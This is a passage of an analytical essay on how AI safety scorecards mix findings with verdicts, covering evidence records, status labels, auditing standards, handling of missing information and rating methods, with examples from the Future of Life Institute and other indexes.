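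Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, asked 2,500 Americans in 2019 to classify twelve statements, ten of them Pew's, as fact or opinion. The average score was about 60%, and 45.7% of respondents got six or fewer right, which is no better than chance. If everyone had guessed, about 61% would have scored that low, so the public does better than guessing, though not by much. People with more education and political knowledge made fewer random errors, but they were about as likely as others to call their own side's claims facts and the other side's opinions. Goldberg and Marquart (2024), in *That’s just, like, your opinion*, asked people in ten European countries to classify six statements about the European Union and found that they also had considerable difficulty.

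Pew deliberately mixed fact and evaluation in two of its survey statements. One was that voter fraud had "undermined" election results, which combines a factual claim about fraud with a standard for what counts as undermining. Most respondents called both statements opinions. Elsewhere in the survey, people who mistook a factual statement for an opinion usually disagreed with it, while those who called a statement factual nearly always believed it. The survey doesn't show whether misclassifying a statement leads people to reject it or whether they call it an opinion because they already reject it. In either case, a sceptical reader who takes "Google DeepMind is backsliding" as an opinion may dismiss the whole sentence, including the checkable fact that the company changed its pledge.

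When a report mixes description with evaluation, readers who trust the assessor may mistake the judgment for fact. Readers who distrust the assessor could make the opposite mistake and treat the facts as part of the assessor's opinion.

Publishers can try to help readers by labelling what they read. In a separate part of its survey, the Pew Research Center attributed statements to Fox News, *The New York Times* or *USA Today*, or left them unattributed. The outlet names made almost no difference to how people classified the statements. The exception was for factual statements attributed to Fox News, which Republicans classified correctly 77% of the time, against 69% for Democrats. No outlet's name changed how either party classified opinions. This suggests that naming the source is not enough, but it is weak evidence about an "opinion" label, because an outlet's name doesn't tell readers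 what kind of statement they are reading.

### Why the verdict outweighs the findings

Ease of use explains much of this. The psychologist Christopher Hsee argued that people give little weight to a number they can't place on a scale from good to bad, even if it is important. *“R” you getting this?*, a paper on public understanding of infection rates, describes how labels and comparisons provide that scale. Few people know whether 34% is a respectable score for an AI company's safety framework, but most learned in school what a C means.

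A second explanation is the halo effect, in which a general impression affects judgments of particular qualities. In a 1977 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same lecturer, who acted warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his accent, looks and mannerisms more appealing, though these were the same in both. The globes seem to have had a similar effect when they made funds look both more profitable and less risky. Higher expected returns usually come with higher risk, so people who expect higher returns and lower risk are probably relying on a general feeling about the fund. Raters are also prone to the halo effect when they score a company, which can bias the scorecard itself.

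Because of the halo effect, a reader who sees only Anthropic's B and OpenAI's C for governance may assume that OpenAI has no public whistleblowing policy, although both companies have one.

Forgetting the source of a judgment may mislead readers further. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles attributed to either trustworthy or untrustworthy sources. At first the trusted sources changed more minds. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, apparently because students remembered the claims but no longer connected them with their sources. Later researchers could reproduce this "sleeper effect" only under certain conditions. If it applies to scorecards, a reader could remember months later that a company "got a D on safety" but forget who gave the grade and by what standard.

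This is the least certain of the three explanations. The 2009 experiments by Peters and colleagues don't support the idea that a verdict immediately makes readers forget the facts, because labels did not impair memory for the quality scores. However, those experiments tested memory for numbers, while Hovland and Weiss studied memory for sources over several weeks, so both results could hold for the same reader.

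### The case for labels

If an assessor published findings without any ratings, many readers would get nothing from them. *Numeracy and the Affordable Care Act* (Peters, Meilleur and Tompkins, 2014) cites a 2003 national survey in which 22% of American adults had "below basic" skills with numbers and only 13% were proficient. People who struggle with numbers tend to rely on whatever is easier to judge, such as price, an anecdote or their mood. In the hospital studies, labels made less numerate people rely less on moods unrelated to the hospital.

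The US health agency AHRQ says in *Why Does the Presentation of Health Care Quality Scores Matter?* that a display that makes good and bad performance obvious can quadruple the number of people who interpret quality data accurately. It adds that hospitals and other providers are more likely to improve when the public can easily judge their scores. This is an important argument for grading AI companies, because a grade that changes a company's behaviour can benefit people who never read the scorecard.

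Researchers disagree about who benefits most from labels. In their 2008 summary, Peters and colleagues say that labels influenced the judgments of people with low numeracy more. Tiede and colleagues expected the same result but found that labels helped everyone about equally. Their explanation is that technical figures, such as a dishwasher's energy use, are hard for anyone to judge without a comparison. If they are right, labels on AI evidence would help engineers and lawyers as well as the general public, because few people in any profession know what a normal result looks like.

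Numbers sometimes work better than simple symbols, though. *The effect of public reporting presentation on patients’ decision making* describes an experiment in Yunnan, China, where people used published data to judge doctors. They identified the best doctors equally well with star ratings and numbers, but their odds of correctly identifying the worst were about 2.6 times as high with numbers. Readers who mainly want to know which AI companies to worry about might therefore do better when assessments show the numbers.

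Which items get a label also matters. In another study reviewed by Peters and colleagues, people chose better hospitals when only the most important quality measure had easily read symbols than when every measure did. Labelling everything can draw attention to minor details. Peters and colleagues also urge "great care" with evaluative words, because telling patients that a test result was "abnormal" changed their perception of risk more than the number itself did. It was unclear whether the larger reaction was the right one.

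The hospital and insurance studies avoid this problem because almost everyone agrees that satisfied patients are better than dissatisfied ones, so a label that makes people use satisfaction scores more is plainly helpful. People agree less about whether an AI company should promise to pause development regardless of what its competitors do. A grade that makes readers give more weight to whether a company has made that promise also makes them give more weight to the assessor's view of whether it should.

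### How far the results apply to AI scorecards

The preference for simple ratings over detailed ones probably carries over best to AI scorecards. It appears in laboratory experiments and in a market worth trillions of dollars, and AI scorecards have the features that produce it: unfamiliar evidence, a familiar grading scale and far more detail than most people will read. Grade cut-offs are also likely to mislead readers. If a grade boundary had fallen in the tiny gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud in the Future of Life Institute's index, readers would have seen two different letters for almost identical results.

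Rankings raise a related problem. Morningstar's globes compared funds with one another, so the top 10% received five globes regardless of how sustainable they were. "First of twelve" is also a relative label. Anthropic earned it in SaferAI's study with a score of only 34%, and readers impressed by the rank could easily overlook how low that score is. The research on infection rates mentioned above describes a comparable risk in medicine, where telling people that they are above or below average can undesirably influence their attitudes to treatment.

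Professional readers such as regulators, investors and procurement officers have time to study the evidence, but the available studies give only limited reassurance that this protects them from these effects. The SPIIN participants were clinicians. In the fund study, the globes affected flows into share classes meant for institutions about as strongly as flows into those meant for ordinary investors. The monthly gap between five-globe and one-globe funds was 0.72% of assets for the institutional classes and 0.60% for the others. Some of the institutional money belonged to individuals saving for retirement, so this comparison doesn't isolate professional judgment.

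Other differences could weaken the effects. Most people have no opinion about a particular emerging-markets fund, but many have one about OpenAI or Meta, and a letter grade may not change it. The Pew results suggest that they would accept the grade as factual if they agree with it and call it opinion if they don't. Investors could also act on a globe rating with a few clicks, but a reader who learns that a chatbot's maker earned a D may have no better-rated product that does the same job, and may depend on whichever one an employer has bought. It is therefore more realistic to look for changes in trust than changes in sales.

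### An experiment that would settle it

A direct test would give readers the same findings about an AI company with and without grades, then measure what they remember and how much they trust the company. Varying one of the findings would make it possible to tell whether a grade helps readers use the findings or leads them to rely on the grade instead, which is otherwise hard to distinguish.

Each reader would get a one-page profile of an invented company, with about ten findings from the kind of evidence that real scorecards collect. For half of the readers, the company has published its whistleblowing policy, and for the other half it hasn't. Everything else in the findings stays the same. The researchers would also assign each reader at random to one of four formats:

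- the findings alone;
- the findings with a rating on each one, so that the rating on whistleblowing changes with the fact;
- the findings with an overall grade of B;
- the findings with an overall grade of D.

The overall grades are the same whether or not the policy is public, which is realistic because one indicator seldom changes a company's overall result by much. Readers would learn at the end that the company and its grades were invented.

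Immediately afterwards, readers would rate their trust in the company from 0 to 10 and mark a list of statements as true, false or not mentioned. Some statements would concern matters the profile left out, such as whether outside experts test the company's models. Four weeks later, the same readers would answer again and also say who graded the company and by what standard. A second trial could replace the grades with loaded wording, so that some readers read that the company "changed its pledge" and others that it "backslid".

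The main question is whether the policy's effect on trust differs between two formats. The study would need about 800 readers in each of the eight groups, or 6,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation at the usual 5% significance level. That is somewhat more people than Pew surveyed, and the study would have to recruit extra readers to make up for those who don't return after four weeks.

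An expert's grade is some evidence, so readers who trust the company more after seeing a B than after seeing a D are not necessarily wrong. The results in the table would be more informative than the grade.

| Result | What it would indicate |
|---|---|
| Publishing the policy raises trust more when each finding has a rating than when the findings stand alone | Ratings help readers use the facts |
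| Publishing the policy raises trust less when there is an overall grade | Readers rely on the grade in place of the facts |
| Readers who saw a B "remember" more good things that the profile never mentioned than readers who saw a D | A halo effect |
| After four weeks, trust still depends on the grade, but few readers can name the assessor or the standard | Readers keep the verdict and forget its source |

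## Recording the facts so that others can check them

Readers who doubt a rating can check the facts behind it only if the assessor has published an evidence record, which lists the findings that support each rating, with their sources, dates and wording. The record also protects the assessor, who can ask a company that disputes a rating which entry is wrong.

### What an entry contains

Each entry needs the exact wording of the source, because a paraphrase can broaden a claim. For example, "Anthropic publishes its system prompts" is true, but it omits two limits that the Future of Life Institute notes in its evidence file. The published prompts cover the Claude website and mobile apps, not the interface that developers use, and they leave out the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

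An entry also needs to give the version of the document and the date the assessor looked at it. The institute gives two dates for Anthropic's whistleblowing policy, February 2026 on one sheet and March 24, 2026 on another, although both sheets link to the same file. Anthropic may have replaced the file, or one of the dates may be a mistake, and a saved copy would show which. Dates matter even more when a company withdraws information, because without them a reader can't tell whether the company stopped disclosing it or never did. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

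The entry should also name the right part of the company. Under the heading "Google DeepMind", the institute lists complaints by a sales employee at Google UK and a former director at Google Cloud. These complaints may be relevant to the parent company's culture, but they aren't about DeepMind.

Finally, the entry should show who makes the claim, using a status label, and what the assessor searched for but did not find.

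### A ladder of status labels

The four labels below run from claims that nobody has independently tested to claims that an official body has ruled on. The examples come from the institute's file.

| Status | Meaning | Example | Wording to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegation | Someone makes a claim that nobody has independently confirmed | An AI engineer claims that Google unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes | "The engineer alleges" |
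| Company's own statement | The company describes itself | xAI states that its employees have whistleblower protections | "xAI says" |
| Outside observation | Someone outside the company inspected a document or product and can show how | The programmer Simon Willison found that Anthropic's published prompts omit the tool descriptions | "Willison found" |
| Court or regulator finding | A body with legal authority ruled on the matter | The US National Labor Relations Board ruled that some of Meta's confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses were illegal | "The board ruled" |

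A label shows where a claim comes from, but how far to trust the claim also depends on what it is about. A company is a good source on what its policy contains but a poor one on whether its managers follow it. Its statements carry more weight when they go against its interest. Similarly, a tribunal that dismisses a claim has decided that the claimant didn't establish a legal case, not that nothing happened.

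Labels can change, so they have to stay attached to the finding. The sales employee at Google UK told a London tribunal that the company had retaliated against her for reporting a manager. Google denied it, and the tribunal later dismissed all three of her claims. The institute records each step in its evidence sheet, but in its discussion of the results it quotes only a reviewer's mention of "retaliation complaints" at DeepMind. Someone who reads only that page won't learn that one of the complaints failed.

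A complete entry might look like the one below. It concerns whether OpenAI has committed to telling governments or other outside bodies about serious incidents.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI |
| Finding | OpenAI reports that it has no written requirement to notify outside bodies of serious incidents |
| Exact wording | "there is no written requirement to notify any external body" |
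| Source | OpenAI's answer to question 29 of the Future of Life Institute's survey, as given in the information-sharing sheet |
| Status | Company's own statement |
| Dates | The institute sent the survey on April 20, 2026 and closed its file on June 3, 2026 |
| Searched without result | Not given in the sheet; the assessor should list the OpenAI policies consulted and the search terms |
| Corrections | None recorded |

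Nothing in the entry depends on whether companies ought to have such a requirement.

### How auditors report facts

In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accountant carries out a list of checks agreed with the client and reports the findings without giving an opinion. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *International Standard on Related Services 4400 (Revised)* (2020) sets the rules for these engagements. It also covers non-financial matters, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions or the passenger numbers that an airline reports to a regulator.

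Under this standard, findings are factual results, and two accountants who carry out the same checks should get equivalent results. Findings don't include opinions, conclusions or recommendations, and readers draw their own conclusions.

The IAASB also gives examples of suitable and unsuitable wording. An accountant can usually write "compare", "inspect", "recalculate" or "observe", because these verbs describe an action. "Evaluate", "test" and "analyze" are too vague unless the report explains what the accountant did, and readers may disagree about what "significant" means. The Future of Life Institute could improve its file by applying the same guidance to the sentence that credits xAI with "regularly" releasing its system prompts. The file gives December 2025 as the last update, about six months before the institute stopped collecting evidence. An accountant would state the facts and let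 readers decide whether the releases are regular: "We inspected xAI's public repository on June 3, 2026. The latest change was in December 2025."

This method still requires judgment, but at an earlier stage, when someone chooses the checks. A developer could pay for a list of checks it knew it would pass. The IAASB tries to prevent this by requiring accountants to refuse work if they know that the procedures don't suit the purpose of the work, for instance because the client chose them to bias readers. The accountant's report must describe every procedure and state that the accountant takes no position on whether the procedures were appropriate. It must also warn that further procedures might have revealed other matters. Assessors of AI companies could add the same warning to their evidence files.

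The revised standard covers engagements agreed since January 1, 2022. The IAASB (2026) has amended it and three other standards as part of a project on the use of outside experts. The amendments take effect on December 15, 2026.

Government auditors usually have to reach a conclusion, so they need a format for recording both facts and judgments. In the United States, they follow the "Yellow Book" of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. The current edition, *Government Auditing Standards 2024 Revision* (2024), applies to performance audits that begin on or after December 15, 2025. *Audit Findings*, a training guide from Graduate School USA, explains the four elements that findings in such audits traditionally have. The criteria are what is required, desired or achievable. The condition is the situation that exists, the cause is the reason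 for any gap between the two, and the effect is the actual or potential consequence. Auditors may then add a recommendation.

The word "finding" is easy to misread. The IAASB uses it to mean a fact alone, while government auditors use it to mean a whole argument that includes a standard. Only one part of that argument, the condition, is a finding in the IAASB's sense.

OpenAI's answer about incidents fits the four-part form as follows.

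| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Criteria | The Future of Life Institute's description of best practice: a clear public commitment to report specific kinds of incident to government, with documented procedures |
| Condition | OpenAI reports that it has no written requirement to notify outside bodies |
| Cause | Unknown |
| Effect | Potential: staff might report an incident late or not at all. The sheet contains no example of this |

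Keeping the elements apart lets a reader judge the same condition by different criteria. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. That duty is to send the report, so the lack of a written internal rule doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, commits companies to tracking serious incidents and reporting them within 2 to 15 days. An assessor who used the code would need to ask whether OpenAI meets this commitment in some other way. Only under the institute's ideal does the lack of a written rule count as a shortcoming without further evidence.

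The cause is the hardest element for outsiders to establish. Government auditors can question officials and read internal files, while an assessor of AI companies rarely can. Without evidence of the cause, the right entry is "unknown" rather than a presumed motive such as commercial pressure. According to GAO's *Requirements*, a page on audit evidence, auditors who rely on information from the audited body's officials should find out what those officials did to make sure it was reliable. The Future of Life Institute is less strict and takes official reports as truthful. It could come closer to the auditors' rule by adding a survey question about how the company checked each answer.

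### When the assessor finds nothing

Missing information is the hardest case because three different statements can look alike. "The company does not do it" is a claim about conduct and needs positive evidence, such as an admission or an inspection. "The company does not say so" is a claim about documents, and anyone can check it if the assessor says which documents were checked. "We did not find it" is a claim about the assessor's search, and readers can judge it only if they know where and how the assessor looked.

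The institute's sheet on incident reporting includes the first and third statements. OpenAI's entry records an admission by the company. For xAI and Mistral, the institute writes "No information found". For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, it summarises Chinese laws that require providers to report certain incidents, without stating what the companies do or whether anyone looked. A reader who skims the column could easily conclude that OpenAI, xAI and Mistral have the same gap, although only OpenAI has confirmed one.

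An assessment can record a practice as "not found" and also include the company's own description of it. The institute found no public plan at Z.ai for monitoring AI models used inside the company, but Z.ai said in its survey answers that it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use and keeps them for at least 30 days. The institute also found no public whistleblowing policy at Mistral, though the company states that it has a formal one. Neither statement proves that the practice exists, but both show that "has no plan" or "has no policy" would overstate the findings.

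A score alone doesn't show whether a company lacks a practice or the assessor lacked information. One of the institute's 29 whistleblowing criteria is whether someone who reports a problem gets written confirmation within seven days. OpenAI scores 10 and the other eight companies score 0. Anthropic's policy is public, so its 0 presumably means that the policy contains no such promise. Z.ai skipped the survey's whistleblowing section and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so their zeros mean that the institute had nothing to assess.

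If companies lost nothing by staying silent, those with poor practices would have a reason to hide them. This is a good argument for rating silence as zero, but the assessor can apply the rating after recording the facts. If the assessor records "no information" and then converts it to 0 under the rubric, readers who dislike the rule can undo it.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores some gaps more generously if the developer explains them. For example, some developers train their models on another company's computers and don't know how much energy this takes. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues gave such a developer a point if it said it lacked the information and named the company that had it. They generally did the same when a contract prevented disclosure, as long as the developer was clear about the contract. This rewards developers for explaining why information is missing,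 though outsiders still don't learn the energy figure.

### How much a search misses

The same index provides rare evidence of how often careful researchers overlook public information. Seven of its 13 companies wrote their own transparency reports, and the research team wrote the other six, for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Stanford CRFM (2025) has published all 13 reports and lists whether the company or the research team wrote each one.

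For the six companies, Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search the same kinds of source separately. Members of the team then compared the results on each of the 100 indicators. The agent had found information that the humans missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company (mean 13), and the humans had found information that the agent missed on 4 to 16 (mean 8). The agent missed information on fewer indicators than the humans did for five of the companies, and on the same number, 16, for Alibaba.

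The humans' mistakes were mostly omissions, while the agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, which took expert knowledge to weed out. The agent did best on how companies distribute their models and monitor their use, where the information is scattered over many pages. It added almost nothing on training data and computing power, which the team attributes to the need to read a few documents closely. It ran on Claude 4, a model from 2025, so current agents may do better. The judges belonged to the team that had done the human search and could have favoured their own work, but the result went against them.

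One search is not enough to support the statement "the company does not disclose this" in an evidence record. Even specialists who spent weeks on the task missed something on about one indicator in eight. Two separate searches also give a rough estimate of how much both missed. Suppose one researcher finds 20 relevant documents and a second finds 15, including 12 of the first researcher's 20, or 60%. If the second researcher also found 60% of all relevant documents, there are about 15 / 0.6 = 25 in total. Together the two found 23, so about two remain. The true number is probably higher, because documents that are hard for one person to find tend to be hard for the other too.

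### No reported incidents

A search for misconduct can miss incidents that nobody reported. The Future of Life Institute found no public or media record of whistleblower cases or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, and its reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of reports. Some wrote that there was "not much to evaluate". Others gave the companies some recognition because "there is also no reported whistleblower or retaliation incidents". All three companies received an F for governance and accountability. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the disagreement affected the average.

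Both groups have a point, and which is closer to the truth depends on how likely an incident was to come to light. Let *p* be the probability, before any search, that a company has retaliated against someone, and let *d* be the probability that a search would find the retaliation if it had happened. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of retaliation is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 30% and *d* is 80%, it drops to about 8%, so the clean record is real evidence in the company's favour. If *d* is only 10%, it drops to about 28%.

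The institute's file suggests that *d* is low for DeepSeek. It cites a Reuters report that Beijing told the company not to speak to the media without approval, and it notes that China has no legal framework for protecting whistleblowers. Neither reason applies to Mistral, a French company, so in its case the same blank may be stronger evidence that there was nothing to find. The institute says it used consistent search protocols for all companies, but its methods section doesn't describe them. If reviewers had known which languages, news archives and court records the staff searched, they could have estimated *d* for each company. Any remaining disagreement about whether a company deserves credit for a clean record would then have been about values rather than evidence.

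### Judgments inside a "collection of facts"

The institute calls its grading sheets "a collection of facts", and apart from the staff's ratings of policy quality, most of their content fits that description. The sheets consist largely of quotations, links and dates, and they label survey answers. But three of them also contain judgments in their wording.

The sheet on company structure describes how xAI "quietly amended its corporate charter" in May 2024, ending its status as a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. "Quietly" suggests concealment, but the facts on the same sheet are more damaging, because in May 2025 xAI was still describing itself to a court as a benefit corporation.

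On the sheet about reporting culture, the main problem is that the institute states disputed claims as facts. It writes that an Alibaba employee made a public accusation of sexual assault "after internal complaints were ignored". A few lines later it reports that a former vice president sued her and claimed that he had not ignored her complaint. The institute also calls her later dismissal "retaliation", although Alibaba said it dismissed her for spreading false information. The institute may be right on both points, but it needed to tell reviewers that these were its own conclusions.

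Word order can also imply a judgment. According to the same sheet, OpenAI fired an executive, "citing sexual discrimination, after she opposed" a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. Each part may be accurate, but "after" can lead readers to infer that she was fired because of her opposition. Reporting the firing and OpenAI's stated reason in one sentence, and her earlier opposition in another, would leave the motive open. In its discussion of the results, the institute refers to the "alleged firing". This puts the doubt in the wrong place, because its own sheet presents the firing as a fact and the open question is the motive.

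The third sheet covers how openly companies talk about extreme risks. The institute describes Anthropic's leaders as "among the most consistent and proactive communicators" of such risks, but also describes a "dissonance" between their warnings and the company's weaker safety commitments. The underlying findings are that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of catastrophic outcomes at roughly 25%, and that in February 2026 the company replaced binding commitments with recommendations for the whole industry. Whether these findings conflict depends on the reader's views, since someone who believes that one company's pause would achieve nothing can accept both without seeing any dissonance.

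Reviewers read these sheets before they graded. The most consistent theme in their comments on this area was a gap between what leaders say and what companies do, which they saw most clearly at Google DeepMind and xAI. As experts, they may well have noticed the gap unaided, but the institute had already drawn a similar contrast in the evidence, so nobody can tell how independent their view was.

The institute could fix this without losing its staff's insights by adding a separate column for comments. The word "dissonance" would go there, next to the quotations that prompted it, and a reviewer could grade before reading the column. Staff would still decide which quotations to include, and a second person with different views on AI risk could check that selection.

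### Letting companies correct the facts

A company knows its own documents better than any outsider, so showing it the record before publication is the obvious way to catch errors. Wan and colleagues sent scored drafts to all 13 companies, including the six that had not submitted reports. The companies had a week for their first reply, and many followed up with emails and meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained the most, at 19 points. The final mean was 40.69, so nearly a quarter of it came from this stage.

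The 9.71 points include more than corrections of the researchers' mistakes. A company might correct the record by pointing to a document the researchers had overlooked or explaining a passage they had misread, or it might change the facts by publishing something new to earn the point. A few score changes came from the team's own efforts to score all companies consistently. The published averages combine all of these, but a change log could separate them by giving each change a date, a reason and a link to the supporting document.

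The main arguments for a factual check are accuracy and fairness. According to the index, companies may also disclose more when they see a low draft score. But the check takes time, and facts can go out of date while companies answer. The index's response stage took up August and September 2025. Participation is also uneven, and Wan and colleagues found that companies that engaged more with the index scored considerably higher. Part of that difference may reflect effort in dealing with the assessors rather than greater openness to the public. An assessor can limit this problem by giving every company the same draft and deadline, and by marking which companies replied.

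The Future of Life Institute surveys companies, but its methods section does not mention companies checking the finished sheets. The institute collected evidence until June 3, 2026 and sent the sheets to its reviewers the same day. Even a short delay for companies to check the sheets would have given Anthropic a chance to clarify the date of its policy and Alibaba a chance to object to the word "ignored".

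Corrections need the same status labels as everything else. If a company sends a public document, the assessor can inspect it and change the entry. If the company only offers an assurance, the entry should record it as the company's statement, so that the factual check does not turn an unverified claim into a finding.

### Whether companies may contest judgments

Companies will also want to argue about the ratings. Wan and colleagues allowed this, and in the index's first edition, in 2023, the team sent companies their scores to rebut. The risk that companies will talk their way to better scores is fairly small for that index, because most of its indicators record whether a company has disclosed a specific piece of information, so disputes are largely about facts. Companies would have much more room to argue for a better letter grade in "governance and accountability".

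Assessors still have good reasons to listen to companies. An assessor can misapply a rubric or use a standard that makes no sense for a particular business. A company may also have an explanation that a fair reader would want to see, such as Anthropic's published reasons for changing its pledge to pause. But the company has a strong interest in a better grade and often has more staff and lawyers than the assessor. If private talks can raise grades, grades will tend to rise for the companies that push hardest, and readers won't know why.

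US government auditors ask the audited body for its views on their conclusions and recommendations as well as their facts, and they include those views in the report. They change the report if they think an objection is valid and the evidence supports it. Otherwise, they explain in the report why they disagree.

An assessor of AI companies could adopt a similar rule and change a rating only if the company showed that a finding was wrong or that the assessor had misapplied the rubric. A company that rejects the standard itself could add a short reply beside the unchanged rating. OpenAI, for instance, could argue that the law already requires it to report serious incidents and that a separate written rule would add nothing. Readers could weigh that argument against the institute's ideal, and OpenAI's original survey answer would remain published for them to consult.

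## Choosing criteria and assigning ratings

An assessor who has recorded the facts still needs a criterion for judging them good or bad. Two assessors can reach opposite verdicts from the same evidence because they took their standards from different sources. They can also disagree when they share a standard, because some rating methods leave more to the scorer's judgment than others.

### Where criteria come from

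Most criteria come from the law, a company's own promises, the practice of its peers, other industries, or the assessor's ideal of how a developer should behave. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had not published a safety framework. How an assessor judges each company for this depends on the criterion.

| Source of the criterion | Standard | Verdict |
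|---|---|---|
| Law | California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must supply one to the EU's AI Office | Mistral signed the code, and could meet this duty by sending a framework privately. Under SB 53, the assessor must first establish that the law covers the company |
| The company's promises | Companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024 agreed to publish a framework | Z.ai and Mistral have not kept their promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba never made one |
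| Peers' practice | The other five companies in the institute's index have published one | All four lag behind |
| Other industries | Operators in fields such as nuclear power and aviation document how they manage risk | All four fall short |
| The assessor's ideal | The institute wants a full framework and a governance structure | All four fall short |

The institute's reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for safety frameworks, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F. No row of the table explains the difference. The institute says Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got slightly higher grades because they have dedicated safety teams. Such teams may well matter, but the institute defines this area as an evaluation of published frameworks. The reviewers were therefore applying a sixth criterion, which the institute mentions only in the discussion.

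Law is the least controversial source of criteria because legislators, not the assessor, chose the standard. But it usually sets only a minimum, and it varies by country. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier AI, so an assessor who relied only on law could fault a Californian company for something a Chinese company is free to do.

A company can hardly object when an assessor holds it to its own promises, but a company that promises nothing can't fail by this criterion. Neither Mistral nor DeepSeek has published a framework, but only Mistral had pledged to, so only Mistral broke a promise. An assessor who used only this criterion would give companies a reason to promise less.

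What other companies already do is good evidence of what is feasible. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best provision found in any of the twelve frameworks would score 51%, while the median company scores 18%. However, a standard based on peers drops whenever the whole industry gets worse. The SaferAI team raises this concern about companies that measure their risks relative to competitors, and it applies equally to assessors who rate companies relative to one another.

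Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from other industries through a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote their study. They call the result an aspirational benchmark because aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods. They also point out that those industries learned gradually from accidents, which may not be possible if an AI failure causes irreversible harm. A borrowed standard could therefore be too strict for AI in some respects and too lenient in others.

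An assessor's ideal can cover matters that no law or competitor has addressed. For example, the institute grades companies on their plans for existential safety and notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address the subject. But readers who don't share the ideal have no reason to accept the rating.

Assessors can combine these sources as long as they say which one they are using. If they don't, compatible statements can look contradictory. For example, the institute lists "commitments for third-party audits" among Anthropic's achievements, and elsewhere quotes a reviewer's comment that the company has "no independent audit". Both can be true, because the achievement is a promise in Anthropic's safety framework, while the reviewer was criticizing the lack of outside checks on its safety tests.

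### Five tests for a criterion

Accountants face the same problem when they give a conclusion on something other than financial statements, such as a company's sustainability report. The International Standard on Assurance Engagements 3000 (Revised), which the IAASB issued in 2013, requires suitable criteria for such work and lists five characteristics that make them suitable.

The institute's indicator on whether staff can raise safety concerns without fear is a good one to test because it is unusually specific. The institute's notes describe best practice as a company where at least 70% of staff agree in an anonymous survey that they can, there has been no credible case of retaliation for 24 months, leaders praise internal critics, and little information leaks because problems are dealt with internally.

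| Characteristic | What it requires | The reporting-culture indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The results help the intended readers make decisions | Passes. Regulators and job applicants would want to know |
| Completeness | The results omit nothing that could reasonably change those decisions | Mostly passes. The institute looks at past cases, non-disclosure agreements, leaders' statements, leaks and departures |
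| Reliability | Different assessors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | Passes in part. Anyone can check the 70% figure, but "credible" needs a definition |
| Neutrality | The results are free from bias | Doubtful. Retaliation is more likely to become public in a country with a free press |
| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the results | Fails as published, because reviewers gave one letter for the whole area of governance |

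Leaks are the weakest part of this indicator. A company with few leaks may have staff who trust its internal channels or staff who are afraid, so two careful assessors could interpret the same record in opposite ways. The 70% threshold is precise, but the institute's evidence sheet contains no staff survey of this kind for any of the nine companies, so reviewers could not apply it.

The institute could make the indicator more reliable by leaving out leaks and counting a case of retaliation only when a court or regulator has upheld it. That would also make the indicator less relevant, since cases take years and many employees never bring one. The accounting standard leaves such trade-offs to professional judgment, but it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Some criteria for AI companies are nearly that vague. For example, SaferAI's criterion "The company has a strong speak-up culture"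 is usable only with a checklist that defines "strong".

A criterion can express a value and still be neutral, as long as neither the criterion nor the available evidence is biased towards particular companies. For example, "Companies should not punish staff who report dangers" expresses a value, but an assessor can apply it without favouring any company.

### Three rating methods

The three main scorecards turn findings into ratings in quite different ways.

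| | Wan and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they rate | 100 indicators for each of 13 companies | 65 weighted criteria for each of 12 companies | Six areas for each of nine companies |
| Scale | Yes or no | Seven levels from 0% to 100% | Letters from F to A+ |
| Who rates | Two team members, separately | One researcher, then two reviewers | Seven outside experts, each in their own fields |
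| What they publish | The disclosure, score and justification for each indicator | A quotation, score, reasoning and suggestion for each of 780 pairs of company and criterion | The evidence, average grades and selected comments |

Wan and colleagues define each indicator in the transparency index with notes on what counts and an example of a disclosure that would earn the point. For 2025 they tightened several definitions that had proved too easy to meet. Companies could previously earn a point with an incomplete description of what a model can do, even one as broad as "text generation". They now have to list the abilities they specifically optimised for after the model's initial training.

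The two scorers agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator, and settled the other 138 by discussion. They would have agreed on some pairs by chance. They initially awarded about 31% of the points, since the average score rose by 9.71 points to 40.69 while companies were responding to their drafts. Two people who each awarded 31% of points at random would agree on 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57%, of the pairs. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for this, divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it gives (0.894 − 0.57) / (1 − 0.57), or about 0.75, which researchers usually consider good on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

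Good agreement doesn't prove that the scores are right, because both scorers worked from the same file and could miss the same document.

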